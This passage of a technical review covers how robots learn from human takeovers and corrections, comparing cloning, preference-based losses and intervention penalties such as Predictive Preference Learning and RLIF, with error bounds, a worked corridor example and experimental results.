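A version that kept the robot's steps but weighted every step equally reached only 74.7% on threading, so the weighting mattered. When Mandlekar and colleagues trained both methods on the dataset collected with HG-DAgger, intervention-weighted regression still reached 87.3% on threading, against 75.3%, so its advantage did not come from better data. The success rates are somewhat too high, since each comes from the best saved version of the policy in each training run, but this applies to every method in the table.

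The corridor has no bottleneck of this kind, and the second half of the loss could do harm there. At steps 0 to 2 the robot drifts toward the wall and nobody intervenes, so the loss trains the policy to keep drifting, and then at step 3 to steer away. A policy that fits both parts perfectly will approach the wall and then swerve. In rod threading, by contrast, the robot's approach is often fine and only the insertion goes wrong, so copying the approach does little damage.

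### What recoveries teach

Suppose the person takes over at 0.40 m, brakes hard and turns. That may be the best action at that point, but a good driver almost never brakes hard in ordinary corridor driving, because they don't get into that position. A robot that learns only from takeovers sees many emergency maneuvers and little normal driving. The images at 0.40 m and 0.60 m also look alike, so the trained network may brake at both.

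Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, measured this effect on a real robot arm that picked up a banana, folded a towel, put a carrot in a pot and put a lemon in a drawer. In some sessions, operators watched the robot and took over when something went wrong or seemed about to. In others, they wore a headset that showed the robot's planned motion in the room, so they could take over before the mistake. The team trained policies with HG-DAgger on each kind of correction and counted unnecessary recoveries, such as backing off when nothing had gone wrong. Over 120 successful episodes, policies trained on corrections made without the preview produced 214 unnecessary recoveries, compared with 21 for policies trained on corrections made with it.

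Unnecessary recoveries waste time, but they don't necessarily make the robot fail. In the tests with the fewest demonstrations, cloning had an average success rate of 37% when trained on corrections made without the preview, 40% when trained on corrections made with it, and 52% when trained on a mixture of the two. A robot seems to benefit from some examples of getting out of trouble, as long as they don't make up most of its training data.

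Cloning also ignores $a_n$. Making $a_h$ more probable must make other actions less probable, but the loss does not determine which ones. A policy that outputs one action per state moves away from $a_n$ as it moves toward $a_h$. A diffusion policy can represent several alternatives, so it may learn to steer away from the wall on some runs and still steer into it on others. One way to use $a_n$ while still treating $a_h$ as correct is to learn the difference between them and add it to the robot's output. Jiang and colleagues also tried this, and on the carrot task with ten demonstrations it succeeded in 24% of trials, the same as cloning.

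Copying is also sensitive to human error. *From Action Labels to Sets* (Li, Pérez-Dattari et al., 2025) argues that flexible policies, such as diffusion models, tend to fit each imprecise action exactly instead of finding the better behavior it approximates.

### Ranking the human's action above the robot's

A weaker loss uses both actions and requires only that the policy prefer one to the other:

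$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}(\pi_n) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \pi_n(a_h \mid s) - \beta \log \pi_n(a_n \mid s)\big)\big].$$

Here $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, and $\beta$ is a positive constant that sets how strongly the loss responds to the gap. The loss falls as $a_h$ becomes more probable relative to $a_n$. Cai and colleagues took this loss from Contrastive Preference Optimization, a method for training translation systems, and built Predictive Preference Learning around it. PVP4Real also ranks $a_h$ above $a_n$, by fitting proxy Q-values.

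A person who takes over early keeps the robot out of trouble, so the log doesn't show what to do in trouble. After a takeover at 0.40 m, for example, the log has no human action for 0.20 m, although the robot may well reach that distance when it drives alone. Predictive Preference Learning uses a forecast both to help the person take over early and to fill this gap in the data.

1. At each decision point, which in the driving task comes once a second, the policy proposes $a_n$. A prediction model computes where the robot would go if it repeated $a_n$ for the next $H = 10$ steps.
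2. The person sees this path as a line of dots on the screen and takes over if it leads somewhere they don't want.
3. At every step under human control, the algorithm stores $(s, a_h)$ for cloning. It also predicts the states $\tilde s_1, \dots, \tilde s_L$ that the robot would reach by repeating its current proposal, and stores the comparison "$a_h$ is better than $a_n$" for $s$ and for each of these predicted states.
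4. It trains the policy on the sum $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{BC}}$.

The number $L$, which is at most $H$, is the preference horizon. Both actions in a stored comparison come from $s$, not from the predicted state. The method assumes that a person who preferred $a_h$ to $a_n$ in $s$ would still prefer it up to $L$ steps further along the path they prevented.

For driving, the prediction model can be as simple as a standard formula for how a car moves, with all other traffic assumed to stand still. Replacing full simulator predictions with this formula lowered the success rate only from 81% to 78%.

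### How far ahead a correction holds

In the corridor, the robot moves 6 cm closer to the wall with each step. Suppose that at 0.40 m the person speeds up while turning away, and that this maneuver needs 0.20 m of room. With less room, the robot hits the wall, and hits it faster than if it had kept drifting.

| Predicted step | Distance to wall | What the person would do there | Is $a_h$ better than $a_n$? |
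|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (now) | 0.40 m | speed up and turn away | yes |
| 1 | 0.34 m | much the same | yes |
| 2 | 0.28 m | turn more sharply | yes |
| 3 | 0.22 m | turn much more sharply | yes |
| 4 | 0.16 m | stop | no |
| 5 | 0.10 m | stop and back up | no |
| 6 | 0.04 m | stop and back up | no |

Every stored comparison is true with $L = 3$, but three of the seven are false with $L = 6$, and those three train the robot to accelerate when it is closest to the wall. In the rows for 0.28 m and 0.22 m, the person would no longer do exactly $a_h$, so copying it would teach too wide a turn. It is still better than carrying on, so the weaker reading, that the human's action is only better than the robot's, holds in both rows.

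But with a horizon as short as $L = 1$, the robot learns nothing about 0.28 m or 0.22 m, and an early takeover makes this worse by leaving more of the dangerous path unvisited. The right $L$ therefore depends on how quickly the situation changes and on the surroundings. A moving pedestrian can make a correction obsolete within a second, but nobody moves in the simple car model.

Comparisons can be wrong even when no forecast is involved. At step 4 of the original example, the person is still in control although the robot already proposes steering away. The algorithm stores $a_h$ as better than $a_n$ even though the two actions are equally good or nearly so. Jiang and colleagues avoid some of these cases by assuming that a person who gives back control has accepted the most recent plan displayed, and they leave that plan out of the rejected examples.

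### What the error bound says

Cai and colleagues prove a bound on how much worse the trained robot can be than the human. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected return of a policy under a task reward, which exists in the analysis although the learner never sees it. Then

$$J(\pi_h) - J(\pi_n) \le \frac{U}{1-\gamma}\big(2\,\delta_{\text{dist}} + \sqrt{K}\,\big), \quad\text{where}\quad K = \frac{\beta M^2}{8} + \frac{\epsilon}{2\beta} + \frac{2(\log 2 + \beta M)}{\beta}\,\delta_{\text{pref}}.$$

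Three of these quantities measure errors:

- $\delta_{\text{dist}}$ is the difference between the states in the comparison data and the states the trained robot visits.
- $\delta_{\text{pref}}$ is the difference between the stored pairs of actions and the pairs one would get by asking the human and the robot to act in each of those states.
- $\epsilon$ is the amount by which the trained policy's comparison loss exceeds the human policy's.

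The constant $U$ limits how much two actions in the same state can differ in Q-value, and $M$ limits how much their log-probabilities can differ under either policy. A longer horizon $L$ adds states that the robot would reach alone, which should reduce $\delta_{\text{dist}}$. It also applies the correction further from where the person made it, which increases $\delta_{\text{pref}}$. The bound makes the trade-off in the wall example precise, but calculating the best $L$ from it would require knowing what the human would have done in states nobody visited.

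The bound is also rather loose. The term $\beta M^2/8$ remains even with no errors. Making $\beta$ smaller shrinks that term but divides the errors by a smaller number, so they add more to the bound. With the best $\beta$ for a given small error, the square root falls roughly with the fourth root of that error, so reducing the error sixteenfold only halves the square root.

The bound compares the robot with the human policy, so it does not help show that a robot can outdo its supervisor. Cai and colleagues list as a limitation their assumption that the expert always knows the best correction and carries it out accurately. Their training loss also includes a cloning term. Predictive Preference Learning therefore relies on the weaker reading, that the human's action is only better than the robot's, mainly in the predicted states. It still treats $a_h$ as correct in the states where the person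 acted.

### Experiments with Predictive Preference Learning

Five students with driving licenses supervised a simulated car in heavy traffic. After 10,000 steps, 2,900 of them under human control, the policy completed 76% of test drives without help. The session took about 12 minutes. PVP reached 46% with 4,900 human-controlled steps, and a policy cloned from 20,000 steps of human driving reached 0%. The human drivers succeeded in 95% of drives.

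Intervention-weighted regression, which had done well with the coffee machine, reached 23%. One likely reason is that it copies any robot action that the supervisor doesn't interrupt. That is reasonable when the robot starts from 30 demonstrations, but a robot that starts without any drives badly at first, and a supervisor doesn't interrupt every bad action.

The preview might explain part of the advantage, since it changes when people take over. The simulated experiments help rule this out for driving, because a trained network stood in for the human and followed the same takeover rule, based on the predicted path, for every interactive method. Predictive Preference Learning reached 80% after 6,000 steps, close to the 83% of the network that supervised it, while PVP reached 56% after 10,000. It also did better on two simulated robot-arm tasks. It reached 80% on wiping a table with about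 200 expert steps, against 58% for PVP with 2,300. On fitting a ring over a peg, it reached 51% against PVP's 35%, with nearly the same amount of expert data.

The most useful results on whether to copy or compare come from tests that removed or changed parts of the method. All of these tests used the driving task, a simulated supervisor and 10,000 steps.

| Training signal | Success rate |
|---|---|
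| Full method | 81% |
| Cloning at flagged steps only | 42% |
| Copying $a_h$ in the comparison data, ignoring $a_n$ | 36% |
| Comparisons with a random action in place of $a_n$ | 38% |
| Comparisons with a random action in place of $a_h$ | 45% |
| Comparisons only, no cloning | 4% |

Copying the human's action $a_h$ in the predicted states did no better than leaving those states out, but using the same states to compare $a_h$ with the robot's action $a_n$ nearly doubled the success rate. We would expect this if $a_h$ is often not quite the right action in those states but still better than $a_n$. Replacing $a_n$ with a random action removed the benefit, so the robot's actual proposal also provides useful information.

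Cai and colleagues also varied the horizon. Success in the driving task peaked at $L = 4$ and fell for longer horizons, but any $L$ from 3 to 5 gave better results after 10,000 steps than PVP did after 15,000. The method also tolerated errors in the forecast, staying ahead of the other methods with random noise of up to 25% of the predicted state's size in driving and wiping, and up to 12.5% in the ring task. None of these experiments used a physical robot, on which prediction errors are unlikely to be random.

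### What a comparison leaves open

Comparisons alone reached only 4%, although the error bound concerns just the comparison loss. The loss depends on the ratio of two probabilities and on nothing else. Suppose the robot can steer away from the wall, steer toward it, or spin on the spot:

| Policy | Away from the wall ($a_h$) | Toward the wall ($a_n$) | Spin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
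| B | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.96 |

Both policies make $a_h$ three times as probable as $a_n$, so they have the same comparison loss. Policy B is still useless, but the person gave no feedback on spinning because the robot hadn't proposed it. If the robot starts to spin, the person will take over again and add a new comparison to the log, but speeds and turning rates are continuous, so there are endless bad actions to rule out. The cloning term solves this by pulling probability toward $a_h$ itself.

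We also can't tell from a comparison how good either action is. The person's action could be excellent or just a less serious mistake, and the robot's could be dangerous or almost as good as the person's. Without a reward function, nothing else in the log measures this. Teegavarapu and colleagues scored corrections and showed that even the ranking can be wrong.

Li and colleagues propose something between an exact target and a comparison. They treat each correction as defining a set of acceptable actions, centered on $a_h$, with a radius proportional to the distance between the two actions:

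$$\hat{\mathcal{A}} = \{\,a : \|a - a_h\| \le r\,\|a_h - a_n\|\,\}, \qquad 0 \le r \le 1.$$

If the robot proposes turning toward the wall at 0.2 rad/s and the person turns away from it at 0.6 rad/s, their actions are 0.8 rad/s apart. With $r = 0.5$, any action within half that distance of the person's is acceptable, so the robot may turn away from the wall at 0.2 to 1.0 rad/s. If the robot had instead proposed turning away at 0.5 rad/s, the acceptable range would be only 0.55 to 0.65 rad/s. Setting $r = 0$ makes only the person's action, $a_h$, acceptable, which reduces the method to behavior cloning. Training raises the total probability of the acceptable actions, and further corrections in the same state narrow the range.

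Unlike a comparison, this rules out spinning, but it does so by assuming that actions near $a_h$ are good and distant ones are bad. Stopping might be an acceptable response to the wall and still lie outside the set. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) extend the idea in *Set-Supervised Diffusion Policy* to diffusion policies that commit to several actions at a time, and report that it makes them more robust to noisy corrections.

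Comparisons can also cover a whole stretch of movement. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) used 876 corrections from 120 people who supervised a robot arm in a pick-and-place task. Wang and Fitzgerald assumed that people prefer the corrected path to the robot's planned path, but not that the correction is optimal. They learned a value function from these preferences and used it to infer where the person wanted the robot to go. The error, measured as the divergence from a target distribution around the true goal, was 0.073 when the two paths were compared point by point and 0.703 when they were compared as wholes. Training used the true goals as well as the comparisons, so the result doesn't show that comparisons alone reveal what people want. Wang and Fitzgerald also did not use the learned values to train a robot.

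### Comparisons and pretrained models

Many recent robots use a vision-language-action model, a large network trained on large amounts of data to turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. Such a policy already works fairly well, so training on human takeovers has to improve it without making it worse at what it can already do.

Xia, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization* that cloning did not help. On four simulated tasks, their base model, OpenVLA, succeeded 40.5% of the time. Cloning on a mixture of demonstrations and supervised runs gave 39.0%, and giving the human's actions more weight gave 39.5%. Their method reached 48%. It makes desirable actions more likely and undesirable ones less likely than they were under the model before training. It counts the robot's last ten actions before each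 takeover as undesirable. On a real robot that had to fit a square part over a peg, their method succeeded in 17 of 20 trials, compared with 13 for both the base model and cloning.

Xia and colleagues did not compare $a_h$ with $a_n$ in the same state, arguing that pairs of good and bad actions for one observation are hard to collect because a robot can't go back and try again. To test an ordinary comparison loss, they created bad actions by adding noise to the model's predictions, which gave the worst result of all, 37.0%. But PVP4Real's log already contains pairs of actions for the same observation, since it includes the proposals that the person overrode.

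Jiang and colleagues do record these pairs. Their policies plan 30 actions at a time (1.5 seconds of movement) and replan every half second, even during a takeover. Their method, PHIL, compares each rejected plan with the 30 actions the robot executed from the same moment. PHIL therefore doesn't need Predictive Preference Learning's assumption that a correction still holds in states nobody visited. The executed sequence may include some of the robot's own actions after the takeover ends. Since a diffusion policy doesn't provide exact probabilities, the loss compares how well the policy reproduces each sequence. A cloning term on the original demonstrations keeps the policy from drifting.

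They trained a diffusion policy with both losses on three kinds of corrections. Each figure comes from 25 trials, so a difference of 4 percentage points amounts to one trial.

| Task | No preview: cloning | No preview: comparison | Preview: cloning | Preview: comparison | Mixed: cloning | Mixed: comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | 56% | 48% | 56% | 56% | 60% | 16% |
| Towel | 48% | 36% | 40% | 68% | 52% | 20% |
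| Carrot | 24% | 24% | 28% | 52% | 36% | 0% |
| Lemon | 20% | 16% | 36% | 40% | 60% | 12% |
| Average | 37% | 31% | 40% | 54% | 52% | 12% |

With the preview, comparison beat cloning on average, and almost all of the gain came from the towel and carrot tasks. Without the preview, comparison did no better than cloning on any task. On mixed data, comparison's performance collapsed, while cloning came within two points of the best average in the table. Jiang and colleagues do not explain the collapse, but the two kinds of corrections may contradict each other. In similar-looking states, the preferred movement may be to back off after a late takeover but to go ahead after an early one. A cloned diffusion policy can keep both movements as alternatives, whereas the comparison loss may make each of them less likely in turn.

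With X-VLA, a pretrained vision-language-action model, PHIL averaged 76.9% success, compared with 57.8% for HG-DAgger. However, PHIL used corrections made with the preview, HG-DAgger used corrections made without it, and no X-VLA test changed only the loss. The preview may therefore account for much of the difference. This matters for PVP4Real, whose supervisors watch the robot without any forecast of its path. In the diffusion-policy tests, ranking the human's action above the robot's had no advantage over copying the human's action when supervisors worked without the preview.

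## What the intervention flag says about the steps before it

A person can often see that a robot is about to make a mistake without being able to correct it well. Someone new to a robot arm may notice that a peg will miss its hole, take over, and miss the hole too. Cloning would teach the robot this clumsy correction, and even ranking the correction above the robot's own action might be wrong.

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023), short for reinforcement learning via intervention feedback, treats each human takeover as a penalty and trains the robot to avoid it. In the paper's example, a safety driver slams on the brakes just before a collision, and the car should learn to stay out of such situations instead of copying the braking.

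### A penalty for the step before a takeover

RLIF starts with a few recorded runs, in which every step has reward 0, and then repeats three operations:

1. The robot acts under supervision. If the person takes over at step $t$, the algorithm gives the transition just before, $(s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, s_t)$, a reward of $-1$.
2. Every other transition gets 0, including those in which the person drives. All of them go into one dataset.
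3. An off-policy reinforcement learning algorithm, meaning one that can learn from actions its current policy didn't choose, trains the policy on the whole dataset.

Applied to the robot that drifts toward the corridor wall, the rule gives these labels:

| Step | Distance to wall | Executed action | Who drives | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.58 m | toward the wall | robot | 0 |
| 1 | 0.52 m | toward the wall | robot | 0 |
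| 2 | 0.46 m | toward the wall | robot | −1 |
| 3 | 0.40 m | away from the wall | person | 0 |
| 4 | increasing | away from the wall | person | 0 |
| 5 | increasing | along the corridor | robot | 0 |

The proposal that the person overrode at step 3 gets no label, since the robot never executed it.

TD learning passes the penalty back to earlier steps. Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$, the policy always drifts, and nobody takes over again. Drifting then has a value of $-1$ at 0.46 m, $-0.9$ at 0.52 m and $-0.81$ at 0.58 m. But once the policy learns to turn away at 0.46 m, drifting at 0.52 m no longer leads to a takeover, and its value rises to 0. Training therefore doesn't favor turning before the last point where the robot can still avoid a takeover.

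The method needs people to take over at the right times, but their corrections don't have to be good. Luo and colleagues assume people are more likely to intervene when the robot's action is worse.

### Supervisors who judge better than they drive

To test this assumption, Luo and colleagues simulated supervisors whose judgment and skill they could set separately. A policy $\pi_{\text{exp}}$ supplies the supervisor's corrections, and a separate value function $Q^{\text{ref}}$ supplies their judgment:

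$$P(\text{takeover} \mid s) = \begin{cases}\beta & \text{if } Q^{\text{ref}}(s,\pi_{\text{exp}}(s)) > Q^{\text{ref}}(s,\pi_n(s)) + \delta,\\ 1-\beta & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With $\beta = 0.95$, the supervisor usually takes over when their own action would beat the robot's by more than a margin $\delta$, and occasionally takes over for no reason. In practice, Luo and colleagues used a relative margin, so the supervisor usually took over when the robot's action was worth less than about 97% of their own. For comparison, another group of supervisors took over at random.

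The robots were a simulated hand that turns a pen, a two-legged walker and a one-legged hopper. In the table, 100 means perfect success for the pen and roughly expert performance for the other two. The last column gives the best of four versions of DAgger and HG-DAgger.

| Task | Supervisor's own level | RLIF, value-based takeovers | RLIF, random takeovers | Best DAgger variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
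| Pen | about 90% | 88 | 43 | 79 |
| Pen | about 10% | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Walker | about 110% | 109 | 107 | 113 |
| Walker | about 20% | 103 | 19 | 20 |
| Hopper | about 110% | 109 | 94 | 87 |
| Hopper | about 15% | 108 | 75 | 25 |

Luo and colleagues report that RLIF performs two to three times as well on average as the best DAgger variant. Across all nine combinations of task and supervisor, the ratio averages about 2.3 and ranges from just under 1 to about 5. The advantage is small when the supervisor controls the robot well and large when they control it badly.

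However, the supervisors that acted poorly in these tests were good at judging when to intervene. On the walker, the weakest supervisor's $Q^{\text{ref}}$ came from data at the 110% level. When Luo and colleagues replaced it with one learned from a 60% expert's data, RLIF's score fell from 103 to 67, and with a 10% expert's data it fell to 34. In that last case, RLIF still beat the DAgger variants but was far from solving the task.

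The hopper results raise another doubt. RLIF scored 75 under the weakest supervisor, three times the best DAgger score, even with random takeovers, which carry no information about the robot's actions. This may be because training started with 50 recorded expert runs. The recordings never receive a penalty, while the robot's own steps sometimes do, so the robot may learn to stay close to the recordings. Plain cloning scored 65 on this task, so some of RLIF's success here probably comes from the recordings. On the walker and the pen, the timing of takeovers clearly matters.

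In a small test on a 6-by-6 grid, the robot had to follow a particular route from one corner to the other. RLIF learned the right moves along that route, but the values it learned differed from the true ones, so it had not recovered the reward behind the route.

Luo and colleagues also tried RLIF with a human operator and a real robot arm, starting from five imperfect recordings. The operator took over with a 3D mouse whenever the robot seemed to be doing badly. After six rounds of training, or about 20 minutes, the arm fit a peg into a matching hole with a tolerance of 1.5 mm in all 20 test trials. In a separate task, it hooked a piece of cloth and pulled it open in 95% of trials after seven rounds.

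### A guarantee and its assumptions

Luo and colleagues prove a bound on how far the robot can fall short of the best possible policy. Let $V^\pi$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ under the task reward, and $V^*$ the highest return possible. If the robot's policy is the best one under the intervention reward, then

$$V^* - V^{\pi_n} \le \min\big(V^* - V^{\text{ref}},\; V^* - V^{\text{exp}}\big) + \frac{\delta\,\epsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

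$V^{\text{ref}}$ is the return of the reference policy that the supervisor uses to judge the robot, and $V^{\text{exp}}$ is the return of the supervisor's own driving. $\epsilon$ measures how often the robot's action differs from the supervisor's. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, a perfect run has a return of 100. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the last term is then 2 for a margin of $\delta = 0.1$ and 20 for $\delta = 1$. The robot is therefore guaranteed to perform well if the supervisor has good judgment and uses a small margin.

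The corresponding bound for DAgger contains only $V^{\text{exp}}$, so it is never lower than RLIF's. Luo and colleagues conclude that RLIF is at least as good as DAgger, but a smaller upper bound on the loss doesn't guarantee a smaller loss. They do show that both bounds are exact in an example with a single state.

The proof also assumes that the supervisor's own driving would never trigger a takeover. If the supervisor drives badly but judges well, many of their own actions will fall well below the reference, so the assumption holds only with a large $\delta$, and a large $\delta$ loosens the bound. The guarantee is therefore weakest for these supervisors, even though RLIF had its largest advantage with them in the simulations.

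### Whether the flag condemns a state or an action

Which action a takeover marks as bad depends on the gate, the rule for when the person takes over. Suppose the person takes over whenever the robot is within 0.40 m of the wall, whatever action it proposes there. RLIF then correctly penalizes the drift at step 2, which brought the robot to 0.40 m. But the flag can't show which action would be right at 0.40 m, because the person would have overridden all of them.

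Pronovost and colleagues show that such a gate can still be useful. To a first approximation, penalizing takeovers moves the robot's policy toward the expert's if takeovers are more likely, on average, in the states the robot visits than in those the expert visits. A gate that flags positions close to the wall meets this condition, but one that flags doorways does not, because a good driver passes through them too. If a supervisor takes over at every doorway, RLIF will teach the robot to avoid doorways, perhaps by never reaching the end of the corridor.

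Suppose the person objects to the robot's proposed action. At step 3 they reject $a_n$, but the penalty goes to the action at step 2, which they had just allowed. The simulated supervisors in *RLIF* use this kind of gate. The theory assigns the penalty to the rejected action, while the algorithm, as written, assigns it to the previous one. This matters little when the robot does nearly the same thing at both steps, as in the drift, but it could matter a lot when the robot's actions change abruptly.

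People usually can't see a proposed action before the robot executes it. The corridor robot chooses a new action every 0.2 s, and the arm in Luo and colleagues' experiments did so every 0.1 s. A supervisor can only watch how the robot has been moving and guess what it will do next. Peng and colleagues write the gate as a function of the proposed action, but they found signs of this limit in their PVP experiments. In a driving simulator, a version of PVP that sampled actions from a learned distribution succeeded in 20% of test drives, compared with 73% for the deterministic version, and needed nearly twice as many human-controlled steps. The supervisors reported that the car swerved too suddenly for them to respond. The two versions also used different learning algorithms, so human reactions may not explain the whole difference.

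### When the person reacts late

When a supervisor reacts slowly, the penalty can fall on a good action. Suppose a supervisor wants 0.7 m of clearance and takes one second, or five steps, to react. The robot drifts closer than that, and the supervisor starts to react. Four steps later, at 0.46 m, the robot turns away by itself. The supervisor takes over one step after that, and RLIF gives the turn a reward of $-1$.

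Enough data might correct this, since drifting past 0.70 m leads to a takeover whether or not the robot turns. TD learning can then trace the penalty back to the drift, but only if the state indicates that a takeover is coming. The camera images don't show that the supervisor has already begun to react.

People also don't intervene at the same point every time. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026, *GAINS*) showed two operators the same failure videos repeatedly, and each operator marked takeovers at inconsistent times. RLIF performed poorly in their experiments on inserting a USB plug with a real robot arm. They attribute this to late or inaccurate takeovers, because the operator's view was partly blocked.

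One simple remedy is to spread the penalty over several steps. *Res-HIL* (Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues, 2026) penalizes the last three robot actions before a takeover by 0.05, 0.03 and 0.018, with the largest penalty on the most recent. The robot arm also receives a task reward of 10 for success and learns partly by copying human actions. On an easy peg task, the full method reached 100% success in 8 minutes. Without the takeover penalties it reached 92% after 30 minutes, and without copying it reached only 20%. The timing of takeovers was therefore useful even with a task reward, though copying the human corrections helped more. Three steps take less than half a second on that robot, so the penalty would miss the start of a mistake that began a full second before the takeover.

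### Comparing interrupted and uninterrupted driving

Penalizing a longer stretch creates the opposite problem, because many of the actions in it were probably fine. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, try to work out which ones caused the takeover. They assume that the supervisor assigns each action a cost $c^*(s,a)$ and takes over when the total over the last $w$ steps passes a threshold:

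$$\sum_{i=t-w}^{t} c^*(s_i,a_i) > \alpha .$$

The threshold $\alpha$ is low for an attentive supervisor and high for a distracted one. One serious error can trigger a takeover at once, while small errors have to add up before they trigger one.

The learner estimates these costs by comparing segments of driving. Let $A$ be a segment that ended in a takeover and $B$ one that didn't. If the supervisor's threshold was at least as high during $A$ as during $B$, then $A$ must have cost more. With $C(A)$ and $C(B)$ for the total estimated costs, the model assigns this ordering the probability

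$$P(A \text{ costs more than } B) = \frac{e^{C(A)}}{e^{C(A)} + e^{C(B)}},$$

and training raises that probability. If the supervisor was less attentive during $B$, the algorithm makes no comparison, because $B$ might have been just as bad.

Suppose the robot in the corridor drifts from 0.70 m to 0.40 m in segment $A$ and the supervisor takes over. In segment $B$, it drifts from 0.70 m to 0.58 m, then turns back and continues without intervention. The first two steps are the same in both segments, so their costs cancel. Only the steps where the segments differ can explain the takeover, and training raises the cost of drifting below 0.58 m relative to turning back. Comparisons with other segments can narrow down the cause further.

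The method requires the threshold, which logs don't usually contain, so Zhu and colleagues ask the supervisor to rate each takeover on a four-point scale. A 1 means the robot had made a minor mistake, and a 4 means it had already crashed or the takeover came too late to save it. The supervisor can give these ratings after the session.

The policy learns both to avoid bad actions and to copy the human's actions. With human supervisors in a simulated highway task, it traveled 928 units on average, compared with 510 for HG-DAgger. It crashed or left the road in 34% of its drives, ending them early, compared with 85% for HG-DAgger. Expert Intervention Learning, an earlier method by Spencer and colleagues that treats the states just before a takeover as bad, traveled only 130 units on average and never finished a drive. At a simulated roundabout, the new method completed 72% of drives and HG-DAgger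 completed 61%. At an intersection, the new method completed no more drives than HG-DAgger, but somewhat fewer of its drives ended early.

Zhu and colleagues also measured how much delay itself hurts performance. They trained HG-DAgger on equal amounts of data from simulated supervisors of a humanoid robot, and its average reward fell from 4,165 with short delays to 3,714 with medium delays and 3,343 with long ones. On the long-delay data, their own method reached 3,863, recovering more than half of the loss, though the results varied by about 300.

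The comparisons did not work by themselves. Zhu and colleagues also added random noise to human actions and trained the cost function to output the size of the noise, which assumes that the original actions were right. Without this extra training, 99% of highway drives ended early. Less accurate ratings of delay raised the share of drives that ended early from 34% to 58%. The method can identify the steps at fault better than a fixed window can, but only with information that the flag doesn't provide.

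### The policies that nobody interrupts

Even with perfectly placed blame, a robot that learns only to avoid takeovers may not do the task. Pronovost and colleagues explain why by representing each policy as a point. A policy's coordinates are the frequencies with which it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less:

$$d^\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\, P(s_t = s,\, a_t = a \mid \pi).$$

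The points for all possible policies form a convex polytope, a flat-sided shape like a triangle or a cube, but usually with many more dimensions.

Let $\phi(s,a)$ be the probability that the person intervenes when the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$. The policy's takeover rate is then

$$\mathcal{I}(d) = \sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\,\phi(s,a).$$

This function is linear, so it reaches its minimum on a corner, an edge or a larger face of the shape. Pronovost and colleagues call this the minimal-intervention face, $\mathcal{D}_{\min}$. All policies on it avoid takeovers equally well.

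For example, a robot in an endless, uniform corridor has one state and three actions: drive on, stand still, or steer into the wall. The frequencies of the three actions add up to 1, so the possible policies form a triangle with one action at each corner. If the supervisor takes over only when the robot steers into the wall, the minimal-intervention face is the edge between driving and standing still. That edge includes both the policy that never moves and the policy that always drives.

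The *informativeness* of a gate is how tightly avoiding takeovers restricts the robot to policies that do the task. Pronovost and colleagues measure it by the largest difference in task reward between two policies on the face:

$$\sup_{d,d' \in \mathcal{D}_{\min}} \langle d - d',\, r^* \rangle .$$

The angle brackets denote the sum of the differences in frequency, each multiplied by the task reward $r^*$ for that state and action. A smaller sum means a more informative gate. If driving earns 1 per step and standing still earns 0, the sum in the corridor is 1, the difference between doing the whole task and doing none of it. If the supervisor also takes over whenever the robot stands still, only the driving corner remains and the sum is 0. Calculating a gate's informativeness this way requires the task reward, which the log does not contain.

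Two extreme gates show the range:

- The supervisor takes over whenever the robot's action differs from the single best one, so $\phi(s,a) = 1$ if $a \ne \pi^*(s)$ and 0 otherwise. The face is one point, the best policy.
- The supervisor takes over only for one bad action in one bad state. The face contains a huge range of policies, most of which may be useless.

If task reward varies by at most $\epsilon$ across the face, every policy on the face is within $\epsilon$ of the best one there. Even that best policy may be worse than the best policy overall if the supervisor interrupts good driving. If the face contains more than one point, no rule for choosing among them is right for every possible task reward.

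### Zero reward for everything else

RLIF has a rule for choosing among policies that avoid takeovers, but it is unhelpful. If at least one such policy exists, we can remove every action that triggers a takeover or makes one unavoidable later. Every remaining step then has a reward of 0, whether or not the robot is making progress. The learning algorithm RLIF uses also gives a small bonus for choosing actions at random, which helps it explore. Pronovost and colleagues prove that, as this bonus shrinks toward zero, RLIF's solution becomes the most random policy that avoids takeovers. In the one-state corridor, such a robot would drive half the time and stand still the other half.

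In practice the outcome may be worse, because people sometimes take over by mistake. Suppose driving properly has a 1% chance of a takeover at each step and standing still has none. With $\gamma = 0.9$, driving is worth $-0.01/(1-0.9) = -0.1$ and standing still is worth 0, so a robot trained to avoid takeovers will stand still. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) warns of a similar effect even when the robot has a task reward, because subtracting the predicted chance of a takeover can make it avoid harmless positions that no operator objected to.

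A supervisor can prevent this by also taking over when the robot stalls, as some supervisors in the PVP experiments did. The value-based gate in *RLIF* has the same effect, because an action that makes no progress has a low value under $Q^{\text{ref}}$. This helps explain why RLIF did so well in Luo and colleagues' simulations. The simulated supervisors intervened over almost any loss of value, so the policy had to do most of the task to avoid takeovers.

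Pronovost and colleagues tested a less informative gate on a simulated lunar lander. They recorded how an expert policy landed and wrote a rule that interrupts the robot only in situations the expert avoided, such as descending too fast near the ground. RLIF learned to stay away from the ground, but how it did so varied considerably between training runs, as expected when many policies avoid takeovers equally well. Pronovost and colleagues' own method, RIFT, which also keeps the robot close to a prior policy, learned to land.

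### Looser standards and later takeovers

Supervisors can also vary in how much they tolerate everywhere. In another set of tests, Pronovost and colleagues had the supervisor intervene when

$$Q^*(s,\pi^*(s)) - Q^*(s,a) > B,$$

where $Q^*$ gives the true value of each action and $B$ is the loss the supervisor will accept. A higher $B$ allows more policies to escape interruption, as Luo and colleagues had also shown for their margin $\delta$. For the lander, the thresholds were 1, 3 and 5. RLIF did well when the threshold was low and got worse as it rose. On a simulated running robot, the half-cheetah, RLIF produced a policy that bounced up and down while moving forward slowly.

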